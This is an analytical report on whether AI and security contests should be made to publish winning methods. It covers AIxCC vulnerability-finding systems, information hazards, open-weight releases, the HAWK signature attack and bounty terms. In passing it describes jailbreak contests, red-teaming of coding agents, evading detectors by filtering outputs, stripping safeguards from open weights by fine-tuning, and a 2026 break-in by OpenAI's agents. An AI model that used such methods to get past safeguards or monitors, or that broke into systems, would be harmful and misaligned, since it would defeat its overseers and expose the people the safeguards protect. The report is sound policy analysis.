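The AIxCC finalists had to publish programs that search real software for security flaws. Criminals can download these programs as easily as volunteers can, whereas a published puzzle solver is unlikely to harm anyone. AIxCC therefore provides the best evidence of the three contests on what happens when a release requirement applies to a tool that attackers could use.

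### Finding flaws and fixing them

A cyber reasoning system (CRS) takes a program's source code and looks for inputs that cause faults. It does this partly by fuzzing, which means running the program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. In most AIxCC systems, a language model also reads the code, picks out suspicious places and suggests inputs that might cause a fault there. An input that reliably causes a fault is called a "proof of vulnerability". The CRS then rewrites the faulty code, rebuilds the program, and checks that the input no longer causes the fault and that the program still passes its tests.

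A maintainer can use the proof to locate the flaw, and an attacker can use it to start building an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to steal data or take control of a machine. The patch mainly helps defenders, but once it is public it also shows attackers where to look in copies that have not been updated.

AIxCC teams had to show that a hacker could reach a flaw, but they did not have to write an exploit, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits, which placed second, told the magazine in 2025 that language models were much better at writing patches than exploits. His assessment was less reassuring by May 2026, when Google reported a criminal exploit, probably built with AI, for a previously unknown flaw (Help Net Security, *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit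 likely built with AI*, 2026).

DARPA's scoring favoured defence. A patch earned up to six points and a proof of vulnerability up to two, according to *SoK*, a study of all seven finalists' code and results by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). But finding flaws is easier to automate than fixing them, because a computer can check a proof by running it, while a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues gave the contest's proofs to Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, it produced 53 patches that passed the automatic checks, but human reviewers rejected 20. Some hid the crash without removing the flaw, and others changed what the program did. The finalists' own systems mostly did better, and about 84% of the patches from the winner, Atlantis, were correct. Even at that rate, a careful maintainer has to read every patch, whereas an attacker who only wants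 flaws can skip patching and review.

### Were the released systems usable?

Four of the seven systems were public on 8 August 2025, the day of the results. DARPA promised the other three "in the coming weeks" in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They were out by 22 September but may have missed the two-week deadline. Buttercup's release included the laptop version its makers had been preparing, according to Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025).

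DARPA was slower to release its own material. It had also promised to publish the contest's data and telemetry within weeks, but in early 2026 Zhang and colleagues still described the full results database and vulnerability data as awaiting release.

The published code was hard to use. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) examined all seven systems and called them "largely unusable" outside the teams that built them. Every team had written its system for a cloud environment that the organisers shut down after the final. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. It was also hard to combine the best parts of several systems. Using one team's fuzzer with another's patcher would have meant rebuilding one of them inside the other team's system.

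The table combines contest scores from Zhang and colleagues with findings from Chin and colleagues on which teams had since made single-machine versions of their systems.

| Team | System | Points for finding flaws | Points for patches | Single-machine version by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Team Atlanta** | Atlantis | 79.6 | 171.0 | No |
| **Trail of Bits** | Buttercup | 52.4 | 100.9 | Yes |
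| **Theori** | RoboDuck | 54.3 | 101.6 | Yes |
| **All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain** | FuzzingBrain | 52.3 | 68.8 | Yes |
| **Shellphish** | Artiphishell | 47.8 | 54.3 | Instructions only |
| **42-b3yond-6ug** | BugBuster | 70.1 | 14.2 | No |
| **Lacrosse** | Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | No |

The contest versions available for download were prototypes. BugBuster was second to Atlantis at finding flaws, but an error in its submission software ruined its patch score. Buttercup and RoboDuck stopped working partway through the six-day final, and Lacrosse crashed after producing more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw.

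The systems were also prototypes that were expensive to run. In the final, Atlantis used $73,900 of cloud computing and $29,400 of model calls over about 143 hours, or roughly $720 an hour. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests add a track with small budgets and another for systems that use open models.

Chin and colleagues, several of whom had built Atlantis, wrote OSS-CRS to solve these problems. It is a free framework that runs different CRSs on one machine, caps each one's spending on model calls, and lets them exchange results. Moving the three main bug-finding parts of Atlantis into it took a little over eight person-days. The port is probably the laptop version of Atlantis that Georgia Tech has described. In a trial on eight open-source projects, the port had 24 hours and at most $50 of model calls for each. It found ten previously unknown bugs, at no more than $40 in model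 calls per bug.

By August 2026, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ported components from all seven finalists' systems and lowered their count of new bugs from ten in eight projects to seven in six. As of March, maintainers had not yet replied about six of the original ten, and may have rejected some of them.

Work that took eight days for people who already knew the code is a serious obstacle for a volunteer maintainer, but a minor one for an intelligence agency or a well-funded criminal group. In the first months, the difficulty of running the systems therefore probably hindered defenders more than the most dangerous attackers. OSS-CRS makes the systems easier for everyone to run.

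Chin (2026), in a talk also called *OSS-CRS*, described the seven published systems as "largely unmaintained". Their owners had archived two of the repositories, three others showed no activity, and only two were active. DARPA required teams to release their systems but not to maintain them, and the systems go out of date quickly because the commercial models they call keep changing.

### The real flaws found during the final

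The organisers had planted 63 flaws in copies of real programs, and the teams found 54 and patched 43. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, which the organisers had to report without revealing them to attackers.

Counts of these real flaws vary by source and date. In August 2025, DARPA announced 18 flaws, six in C programs and 12 in Java, and 11 patches, all for Java flaws, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws in ten projects, with 12 patched. *Hack to the Future*, by Woeste of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), gives 27. OSTIF is a non-profit that handled the reports with the security firm Ada Logics. The higher totals probably reflect further checking after DARPA announced the results.

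Ada Logics reproduced all 27 findings before anyone contacted the maintainers, so that the contest would not add to the false reports they already receive. Some of the 27 still turned out not to be security problems. The Apache POI project, for example, tells users to expect errors when they process documents, so an input that only causes an error does not count as a flaw. Google's free fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, had already found one of the others. Maintainers had fixed several before the reports arrived, perhaps because teams had given them the fuzzing code that exposed the bugs.

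DARPA published the first four systems while the organisers were still reporting these flaws. Anyone could have run a published system on the same projects and perhaps found the same flaws before a fix was ready. The risk was probably small, since few outsiders could get the systems working quickly. But it lasted for months. Zhang and colleagues say coordination over unpatched flaws continued into early 2026. DARPA could have avoided the risk by delaying the release until maintainers had fixed the flaws or a set period for fixing them had passed.

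### Who has used the systems since

To encourage use after the contest, DARPA and its partner agency for health research, ARPA-H, offered the finalists another $1.4 million. Sabin (2025) reported in *New competition spawns a lifeline for critical infrastructure security* that the agencies would pay this money in stages as teams showed that infrastructure organisations were using the tools. ARPA-H added $20 million to develop the technology for medical devices and health software.

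By March 2026, when the bonus scheme ended, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database program SQLite, and DARPA had awarded $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The article gives $10,000 as the maximum per project, but the total is exactly $10,000 per vulnerability, so DARPA may have paid by the vulnerability. The payments seem to have rewarded teams more for finding and fixing flaws with their own systems than for getting a hospital or power company to adopt those systems.

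Such organisations have been slow to adopt the systems. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Others didn't understand how the systems would work on their equipment, thought their own security staff were enough, or couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success working with the US health department to find flaws in medical devices, but it built a new system for much of that work because device software usually comes without source code.

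The FuzzingBrain team has published the longest public list of flaws found after the contest. During the contest, its system found 28 flaws, six of them real, according to *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025). By February 2026, the team had found 62 more in 26 open-source projects and rated 22 of them high or critical in severity. Maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. The other 26 were unpatched when the team published its list, which gives attackers more than enough information to know where to start looking because it names the affected programs and often the faulty component.

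Team Atlanta has used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects. Maintainers had fixed nine of them when Woeste wrote. 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 vulnerabilities in and around the Linux kernel and 10 in other programs. DARPA's total of 83 probably includes some of the same flaws, so adding these totals to it would count those flaws twice.

The numbers are good evidence that the systems work outside the contest, but weaker evidence that the release requirement helped. The teams that built the systems made nearly all of the finds, and they could have done so without publishing any code. The requirement's contribution is what other people did with the code. Public figures probably understate this use, because a maintainer who ran Buttercup on a small project and fixed two bugs might never tell anyone. The clearest case so far is OSS-CRS, whose developers could not have ported parts of six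 rival systems if those systems had stayed private.

Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, had accepted OSS-CRS in April 2026 under its working group on AI security. OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain and has set up a special interest group for CRSs. One of the group's jobs is to have people check reports and patches before they reach maintainers. Diecks supports this with a manual review of 630 AI-written patches, which found that between 20% and 40% were wrong even though they had passed every automatic test.

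### Arguments for and against publishing them

DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, argued that defenders need the systems immediately because existing methods of finding flaws are slow and expensive and depend on a few experts, while attackers already use AI. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest, added that others could improve published tools and developers could use them to catch flaws before releasing their software.

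Zhang and colleagues defend publication by arguing that a CRS repairs flaws as well as finding them. They compare it to OSS-Fuzz, which has helped open-source projects find their own bugs for years even though attackers can also use fuzzers. The comparison is partly fair, but people can use a CRS to find flaws without repairing them. The parts of Atlantis that Chin and colleagues ported first were all for finding bugs, and each could run separately.

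Attackers also had good free tools before August 2025. Under ideal conditions, Zhang and colleagues' ordinary fuzzing software found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The seven finalists together found 22 that it missed. Because defenders could also have used free fuzzers, the release helps both groups less than the contest results suggest, though the extra flaws are the ones that fuzzing alone is worst at finding.

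Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, raised the main objection to publishing the systems when he told Cybersecurity Dive that the same tools could give attackers an advantage. The size of that advantage depends on how quickly people install patches. The AIxCC systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, but Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the US health department, said that patching a vulnerability in health care can take an average of 491 days, compared with 60 to 90 days in most other industries. If an attacker and a maintainer run the same CRS and find the same flaw on the same day, a typical hospital stays exposed for more than a year, even if the maintainer publishes a correct patch within the hour. Hospitals were among the organisations the contest was meant to protect, and they would benefit much more if maintainers could run the tool well before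 attackers did.

Maintainers can also suffer from too many reports. Chin and colleagues note that the curl project closed its bug bounty after unconfirmed AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers, and that the maintainers of FFmpeg, a video program, criticised Google for reporting valid bugs without patches. A CRS report that includes a proof and a patch is better than either kind. But if hundreds of people run a CRS on the same popular project, its maintainers may receive hundreds of reports of the same flaw.

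Most of the released systems call commercial models, which makes them costly for volunteers but also makes misuse a little harder. The companies behind those models can watch for suspicious use and close accounts, as Google does with people who abuse Gemini, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This protection is limited because OSS-CRS lets users switch to a model on their own machines by changing a configuration file.

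### No known case of misuse

No public report appears to link a released AIxCC system to an attack. Google's May 2026 report does not seem to involve an AIxCC system. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of how attackers use AI, found many people using AI to look for vulnerabilities, but nothing in it points to an AIxCC system.

The lack of identified misuse is weak evidence that nobody has misused the released systems. Investigators usually see the exploit, not the tool that found the flaw, and a flaw looks the same whether a cyber reasoning system or a person discovered it. If attackers had used the systems in ten attacks, and investigators had a 2% chance of identifying the tool in each, the chance that they would have identified none is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Someone who had put the probability of such misuse at 50% should therefore lower it only to about 45%.

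Even if releasing the AIxCC systems has been safe so far, that does not show that the next contest's release would be. The systems were hard to run for the first several months, and by spring 2026 attackers could choose from stronger general-purpose models. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release publicly, Nighswander responded that people in the field had been living in that world for a while. A contest would run a much larger risk if it published a tool that was far ahead of anything else available and easy to use from the first day.

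In March 2026, criminals added code to LiteLLM, a program for connecting to AI models, to steal passwords and access keys, according to SiliconANGLE. Five of the seven finalists used LiteLLM, and so does OSS-CRS. There is no sign that the criminals were targeting people who run CRSs, but anyone who installed the altered version while setting one up could have had their keys stolen. Volunteers who rely on an unmaintained security tool may not hear about such a problem in time.

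### The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge. In its final in August 2016, seven automated systems attacked each other's programs and defended their own. DARPA (2016) named Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, the winner. Xandra, from a joint team of the company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia, came second, and Mechanical Phish, from the mostly student team Shellphish, third. The three teams won $2 million, $1 million and $750,000, according to Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*.

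Publication was evidently optional in DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC). Shellphish open-sourced its whole system, and *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017) reports that no other team had done so by then. ForAllSecure kept its system, Mayhem, private and went on to sell it as a product. The company said in *Mayhem Wins DARPA CGC* that it would put the prize towards its goal of automatically checking the world's software. It is less clear what became of the other five systems.

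One of the seven finalists published its system in 2016, and all seven did in 2025. Other things had also changed, including the size of the prizes and the field's habits, but the difference is too large to explain easily without the release requirement. This is better evidence than anything from the ARC Prize or AIMO that such a rule can make teams publish work they would otherwise have kept private.

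Publishing the code didn't guarantee that anyone would maintain it. ForAllSecure had paying customers, so it had a reason to keep improving Mayhem, while most of the AIxCC repositories were inactive within a year or so. Theori published RoboDuck and also sells a system called Xint. Nighswander was also on the winning team in 2016, so some of what that team learned reached a later contest even though its code stayed private.

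Shellphish's earlier release of Mechanical Phish is a limited test of whether publishing an attack tool is safe. Mechanical Phish carried out more successful exploits than any other system in the 2016 final, but it attacked small programs written for DECREE, an operating system that DARPA made for the contest. The AIxCC systems did not have to write exploits, but they work on software that hospitals and power companies use.

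## When publishing a winning method can do harm

No known attack has used a released AIxCC system, but another contest might produce something much easier to misuse. The problem is most pressing for safety contests, which reward people for finding, measuring or repairing ways AI systems fail or do harm. A team that wins by getting past a chatbot's safeguards has a method that criminals could also use, and a release requirement copied from the ARC Prize would make the team publish it.

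The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. The danger can lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, but a general idea can be enough, because a skilled reader can work out the details. Showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it, so a sponsor that posts a winning attack's score creates some risk even if it keeps the attack secret. Drawing attention to known facts can also be hazardous, since an adversary has many possible methods to search through and a large prize shows where defenders think they are weakest. But clumsy secrecy can backfire, because people tend to assume that a suppressed idea is valuable.

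Bostrom catalogued these hazards but did not estimate how common or serious they are. An organiser deciding about a particular entry also needs to know who would use it and for what.

### What safety contests produce

Many entries are likely to be measurements or repairs, such as a test of how often medical chatbots recommend dangerous doses, or a training method that makes them do so less often. Publishing these is usually safe, and a repair does little good until developers adopt it. Publication still carries some risk, because a test that compares ten chatbots shows an attacker which one is weakest, and a repair, like a software patch, reveals the flaw in unrepaired copies.

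Detectors are riskier to publish, because anyone who wants to evade one can use a private copy to check their work before anyone else sees it. A detector might flag AI-written news articles, or a model that is hiding what it is doing. If a detector catches 95% of fake articles, someone with a copy can write 100, throw away the 95 it catches and post the other five. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reports that the makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, used its detector as a filter. The articles that passed were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them.

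Another contest might ask for prompts that make a model give answers its developer trained it to refuse. The developer needs these prompts to repair the model, but most other defenders can do little with them, while anyone can paste one into a chat window. A company that hosts its own model can fix it for all users at once, which makes the old prompts mostly harmless, but people can keep using the unrepaired version of an open-weight model indefinitely.

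Researchers also deliberately train models to misbehave, for example by giving wrong answers on one subject, and then test whether other people can find the fault. A contest in auditing AI models needs something like this because the organisers have to know which faults are there to be found. A small model that lies about geography is about as harmless as a puzzle solver. But a highly capable model trained to help with break-ins could be used for them as soon as it was published. Publishing its training recipe may be nearly as bad if a strong base model is available to everyone.

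Finally, some safety methods also raise capability. Training a model to check its own reasoning may reduce its mistakes and make it better at other tasks, including ones that its developer cannot yet make safe. Most users of the published method are rival developers, who may mean no harm but each get a stronger model sooner. Bostrom describes a similar problem in military research, where a country far ahead of its rivals can lose security by inventing faster, because its discoveries leak and both sides reach more destructive weapons earlier. The ARC Prize and AIMO spread capability-raising methods on purpose, but the sponsor of a safety contest might consider the same effect harmful.

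One entry can have several parts. A winning audit might include a test, a hundred prompts and a retrained model, and the test could be safe to publish even if the prompts were not.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote in response to a dispute about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish a flaw after giving the software's maker time to fix it. They said malicious people would build such models anyway and defenders needed to study them. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the original was futile.

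Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether these arguments hold outside computer security. Publication does little for attackers who would have obtained the knowledge anyway, or for those who cannot understand or apply it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a method but not to invent it. The zone differs for each part of a release. A new insight helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves, code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and trained weights help those who could not have paid for the training.

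Publication helps defenders only if a defence exists and can reach the people at risk. Software flaws meet this standard well, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, one building at a time. Publishing nuclear engineering is even less useful to defenders, because a centrifuge design helps people make a bomb but doesn't help them build a better shelter.

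Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse often resembles flaws in locks more than flaws in software. AI can imitate people, so an attacker can exploit ordinary habits instead of faulty code. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice by phone, and no software patch can stop employees trusting a familiar voice. A detector might recognise the fake, but the company would have to monitor its calls and tolerate false alarms. The defenders are also often large technology companies, which are more likely than most attackers to discover a method without help, so they need publication less. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research increases misuse overall in a significant fraction of cases.

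They consider only security, so a publication that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worthwhile for its benefits to science. Their argument also applies to some safety-contest results better than others. As with software, one company can repair a flaw in a hosted chatbot for everybody, though the cause may lie too deep in the model for a quick fix. Software can also be harder to protect than they suggest. Hospitals, for example, can take 491 days to patch a flaw. AI coding agents have probably changed the Goldilocks zone too. People who could not have implemented a published method can now ask an agent to do it, while skilled attackers can more easily find the method without the publication.

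### Nobody can recall released weights

A sponsor cannot take back a paper or a program either, but model weights are a special case because they contain abilities that may have cost millions of dollars to create. Hosting platforms can delete a model, which stops many casual users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), determined users can still get it from anyone who kept a copy, and the developer cannot make people install a corrected version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as irreversible, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later. This view is somewhat more credible because Z.ai, which publishes some of the strongest open-weight models, helped write the framework.

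Users can also remove a model's safeguards by training it further. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that this can take minutes and a few dozen examples. AISI also tested leading open-weight models on hacking tasks for its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the safeguards barely hindered the testing.

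A more promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reported that models trained this way resisted tampering, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports a tenfold advantage for filtering over defences added after training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the resistance came instead from how the model's parameters were represented, because changing that representation made an unfiltered model look resistant too. If this is right, a sponsor has no dependable way to make a dangerous model safe before releasing it.

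*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues against restricting downloads, partly because customers who are allowed to retrain a closed model can strip its safeguards, just as they could with a downloaded one. That criticism is fair, but the owner of a closed model can close an account or withdraw the model, and neither step would stop someone from using a downloaded copy.

Most contest winners would add much less risk than a new frontier model. A team that retrains a public Qwen model releases something only slightly different from what everybody already has. Tse and colleagues recommend judging a release by the risk this difference adds, its "marginal risk". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can still add up over many releases, which matters for a contest that publishes several winners every year.

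Keeping a model closed may also delay the spread of its capabilities by only a few months. AISI found that the best open-weight models were about as good at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months as of October 2026.

### A worked example

Publishing a winning method is better than restricting it if the extra benefit to defenders exceeds the extra harm attackers do. Suppose defenders would avoid $120 million of losses if the sponsor published the method, and $100 million if the sponsor gave it only to selected organisations. Attackers would do $40 million of harm with the published method. If it was restricted, a few attackers would still get it and do $5 million of harm. Publishing would then prevent another $20 million of losses but add $35 million of harm, for a net loss of $15 million.

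Now suppose that, in three cases out of four, attackers would discover a restricted method for themselves and do the full $40 million of harm. The expected harm under restriction rises to

0.75 × $40 million + 0.25 × $5 million = $31.25 million.

Publishing adds only $8.75 million to that, so it now comes out $11.25 million ahead. If q is the chance that attackers find the method anyway, publishing is better when

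20 > (1 − q) × 35,

which means when q is above 3/7, or about 43%.

Older estimates of rediscovery for software flaws are far below that. The research organisation RAND estimated 5.7% a year, according to Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found that 12.7% had more than one independent discoverer. The highest rate was 21.9%, for Android. If q were 12.7%, publishing in the example would lose $10.6 million.

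AI has sharply increased how often different researchers find the same flaw in at least one large project, the Linux kernel. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires anyone who finds a flaw with AI assistance to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find the same flaw, often on the same day. The kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026) reported in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that duplicates were arriving within the few days it takes to merge a fix. The kernel's developers still ask people not to post a reproducer, the input that triggers the flaw, because an attacker could use it immediately.

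These figures give only a rough estimate of q, because they count researchers who reported a flaw and leave out attackers who found one and kept it secret. Shevlane and Dafoe also object to factoring in the chance that another researcher will publish the same result. If all researchers reasoned that way, they would all publish, so Shevlane and Dafoe suggest asking what decision the whole field should make. A contest organiser has more reason than a single researcher to accept this approach, since the organiser's rule binds every winner and other contests may copy it.

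Contest methods may be fairly easy to rediscover. Rival ARC teams nearly matched MindsAI without its code. But those teams were strong, had a public score to aim for, and had heard the general idea, so an ordinary criminal might take much longer.

Restricting a method can still be worthwhile when others are certain to rediscover it, but slowly. If the $40 million of harm would be spread evenly over two years, and attackers would have an equally good method after six months, restriction prevents a quarter of the extra harm, again $8.75 million. But harm from a software flaw may come mostly in the first few weeks, before people install the patch. In that case, a six-month delay could prevent nearly all of it.

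### The case for requiring release anyway

Supporters of mandatory openness could start by disputing that the restricted method would save defenders $100 million. A sponsor's list of approved recipients is likely to include large companies and government agencies but leave out volunteer maintainers, small hospitals and most organisations in poorer countries. If the restricted method saved defenders only $80 million, publishing would add $40 million in savings and $35 million in harm, so it would be the better choice even if nobody rediscovered the method.

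Restrictions can also hinder defenders in an emergency. After the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face needed an AI model to help investigate. The safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests, so it used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to persuade anyone that its request is legitimate.

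Scrutiny is especially valuable for safety work, because a false claim of safety can itself do harm. For example, a government might allow developers to release a model because filtering supposedly makes it resistant to tampering. Critics of that result had to change how an unfiltered model represented its parameters, which they could hardly have done through a chat window. A few reviewers chosen by the sponsor might have thought of the same test, but somebody is more likely to think of it if more people can examine the work. Publication also lets others try to reproduce a result.

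Sharing a method with a secret list of recipients also requires trust that the sponsor may not deserve. If an AI company pays for a contest on its own model, outsiders cannot tell whether it withheld the winning attack because the attack was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. Winners can misuse the exception too. If danger is an accepted reason not to publish, a start-up can collect the prize and keep a valuable method secret by calling it dangerous. A rule that every winning method must be published removes both excuses. And if a restricted method leaks, attackers may have it while most defenders do not, which is worse for those defenders than publication.

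These are strong reasons to publish most results and to require anyone who wants an exception to justify it to someone independent. But a sponsor can accept them without promising, before the contest opens, to publish whatever wins.

### Deciding before anyone has seen the result

Suppose nine results in ten are harmless and publishing each one is worth $20 million more than restricting it. Publishing the tenth would do $300 million of net harm. A sponsor committed to publishing everything expects

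0.9 × $20 million − 0.1 × $300 million = −$12 million.

A sponsor that decides after seeing the result, and always judges correctly, publishes only harmless results and has an expected gain of $18 million. Real reviewers make mistakes. If they withhold a fifth of the harmless results and publish a fifth of the dangerous ones, the expected gain falls to $14.4 million − $6 million = $8.4 million, which is still much better than publishing everything.

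But review isn't always worthwhile. If only one result in a hundred were dangerous, publishing everything would be worth $16.8 million, compared with $15.2 million under the same fallible review. Contests for puzzle solvers and olympiad mathematics probably don't need review, so their organisers can reasonably commit in advance to publishing everything. Review is probably worthwhile for a contest that pays people to defeat safeguards.

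Withholding a harmless method is also easier to correct than publishing a dangerous one. A sponsor that withholds a harmless method can publish it three months later, losing three months of benefit, but it can do almost nothing once a dangerous method is public. Z.ai took advantage of this difference in August 2026, when it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Many organisations take much longer than two weeks to install a patch, but Z.ai could have extended the delay if the tests had gone badly.

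A contest's subject does not reliably predict whether the winning method will be safe to publish. A team building a detector might discover a way to evade every detector, and a team publishing a harmless repair might have to explain an attack that still works on other companies' models. Conditions can also change during the contest. When the AIxCC finalists agreed to publish, nobody knew what tools attackers would have a year later.

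A fixed rule also gives teams a reason not to look closely at how others might misuse their work. Suppose two teams find similar attacks and only one recognises the danger. To withhold its attack, that team has to give up its prize, perhaps $25,000, and the money passes to the team that publishes.

### The HAWK attack

Publication worked well in July 2026, when Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) notes that researchers at the university were among HAWK's designers. HAWK was a candidate in a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for signatures that would survive attacks by quantum computers. NIST publishes every candidate so that people can try to break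 it before anyone relies on it.

HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in its underlying mathematical structure. Two cryptographers, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had already shown that such a symmetry would allow a faster attack, but their work did not include one that affected HAWK, according to The Hacker News (2026). Their paper was hazardous in Bostrom's sense because a capable reader could learn from it what to look for. Working with a researcher who was not a specialist in the field, the model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find the symmetry, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

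The attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version the designers provided as a practice target, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The full-sized versions became weaker but remained impractical to break. Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July, with a post to NIST's public mailing list. A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK roughly 17 hours after the post, according to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026). The designers said the obvious repairs, such as doubling the scheme's parameters, would make it uncompetitive.

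Attackers gained almost nothing, because nobody was using HAWK to protect anything. Defenders learned not to adopt it, and the remedy was easy because NIST only had to remove one candidate from a list. Anthropic was still somewhat cautious. The code it released works only on HAWK-256 and rejects the larger versions, according to The Hacker News, so others could check the attack without receiving a ready-made program for the full scheme. This gave limited protection, since the accompanying paper describes the method in full.

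The same publication could have been disastrous if the attack had been practical against a scheme that banks and web browsers already used. Replacing the scheme everywhere might have taken years, and attackers could have started using the published code that day. A rule like AIxCC's, which required publication within two weeks of the final, would apply in both cases. Anthropic raises this possibility in its announcement but does not settle what researchers should do, and it calls on universities, governments and industry to help find an answer.

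## Release terms for contests with hazardous results

Few organisers can count on a remedy as easy as NIST's for HAWK, so they need to decide before entries open who will see a dangerous result and when. Past terms have ranged from confidentiality agreements to publishing every finding once entries close.

### Terms already in use

Pwn2Own is a contest in which researchers use previously unreported flaws to break into fully updated phones, printers and other products. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company Trend Micro that buys and reports software flaws, runs it several times a year. For the October 2026 contest in Cork, Ireland, it offered between $20,000 and $300,000 per target. A successful contestant must immediately hand over the working exploit and a paper explaining each step. The organisers pass the flaws and techniques to the affected companies and keep the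 exploit as their property. They paid $1,262,000 for 98 flaws in Cork (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*), or about $12,900 each.

Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* gives a company 120 days to fix a flaw. If the company misses the deadline without a reasonable explanation, the organisers publish a limited advisory telling users how to protect themselves. Pwn2Own may have a shorter limit, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* reported 90 days for the May 2026 contest. In the meantime, researchers must keep the flaws they find secret or lose their place in the programme, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Frequently asked questions*. This secrecy rule is nearly the opposite of a release requirement, although the flaws eventually become public.

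The Cork contest also offered $40,000 each for breaking into two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. But the rules excluded jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) unless they also crossed a security boundary on the computer.

OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks through private contests about biology. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first entrant to get GPT-5 to answer all ten test questions with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) again offered $25,000, with five questions. That July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. OpenAI chooses the entrants, who sign a confidentiality agreement. In the 2025 and April 2026 contests, the agreement covered prompts, answers, findings and communications. On its face, that wording stops a successful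 entrant from telling anyone that the safeguards failed. OpenAI announced no end date for the confidentiality.

In August 2025, OpenAI held a public contest in red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, on its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The prize fund was $500,000. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI promised to publish a report and a test set based on the confirmed findings. Under the rules in *Red-Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), entrants could submit up to five findings, had to keep them private on Kaggle until the deadline, and competed for ten prizes of $50,000. Durner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, counts more than 600 submissions and says that fifteen teams presented at a closing workshop.

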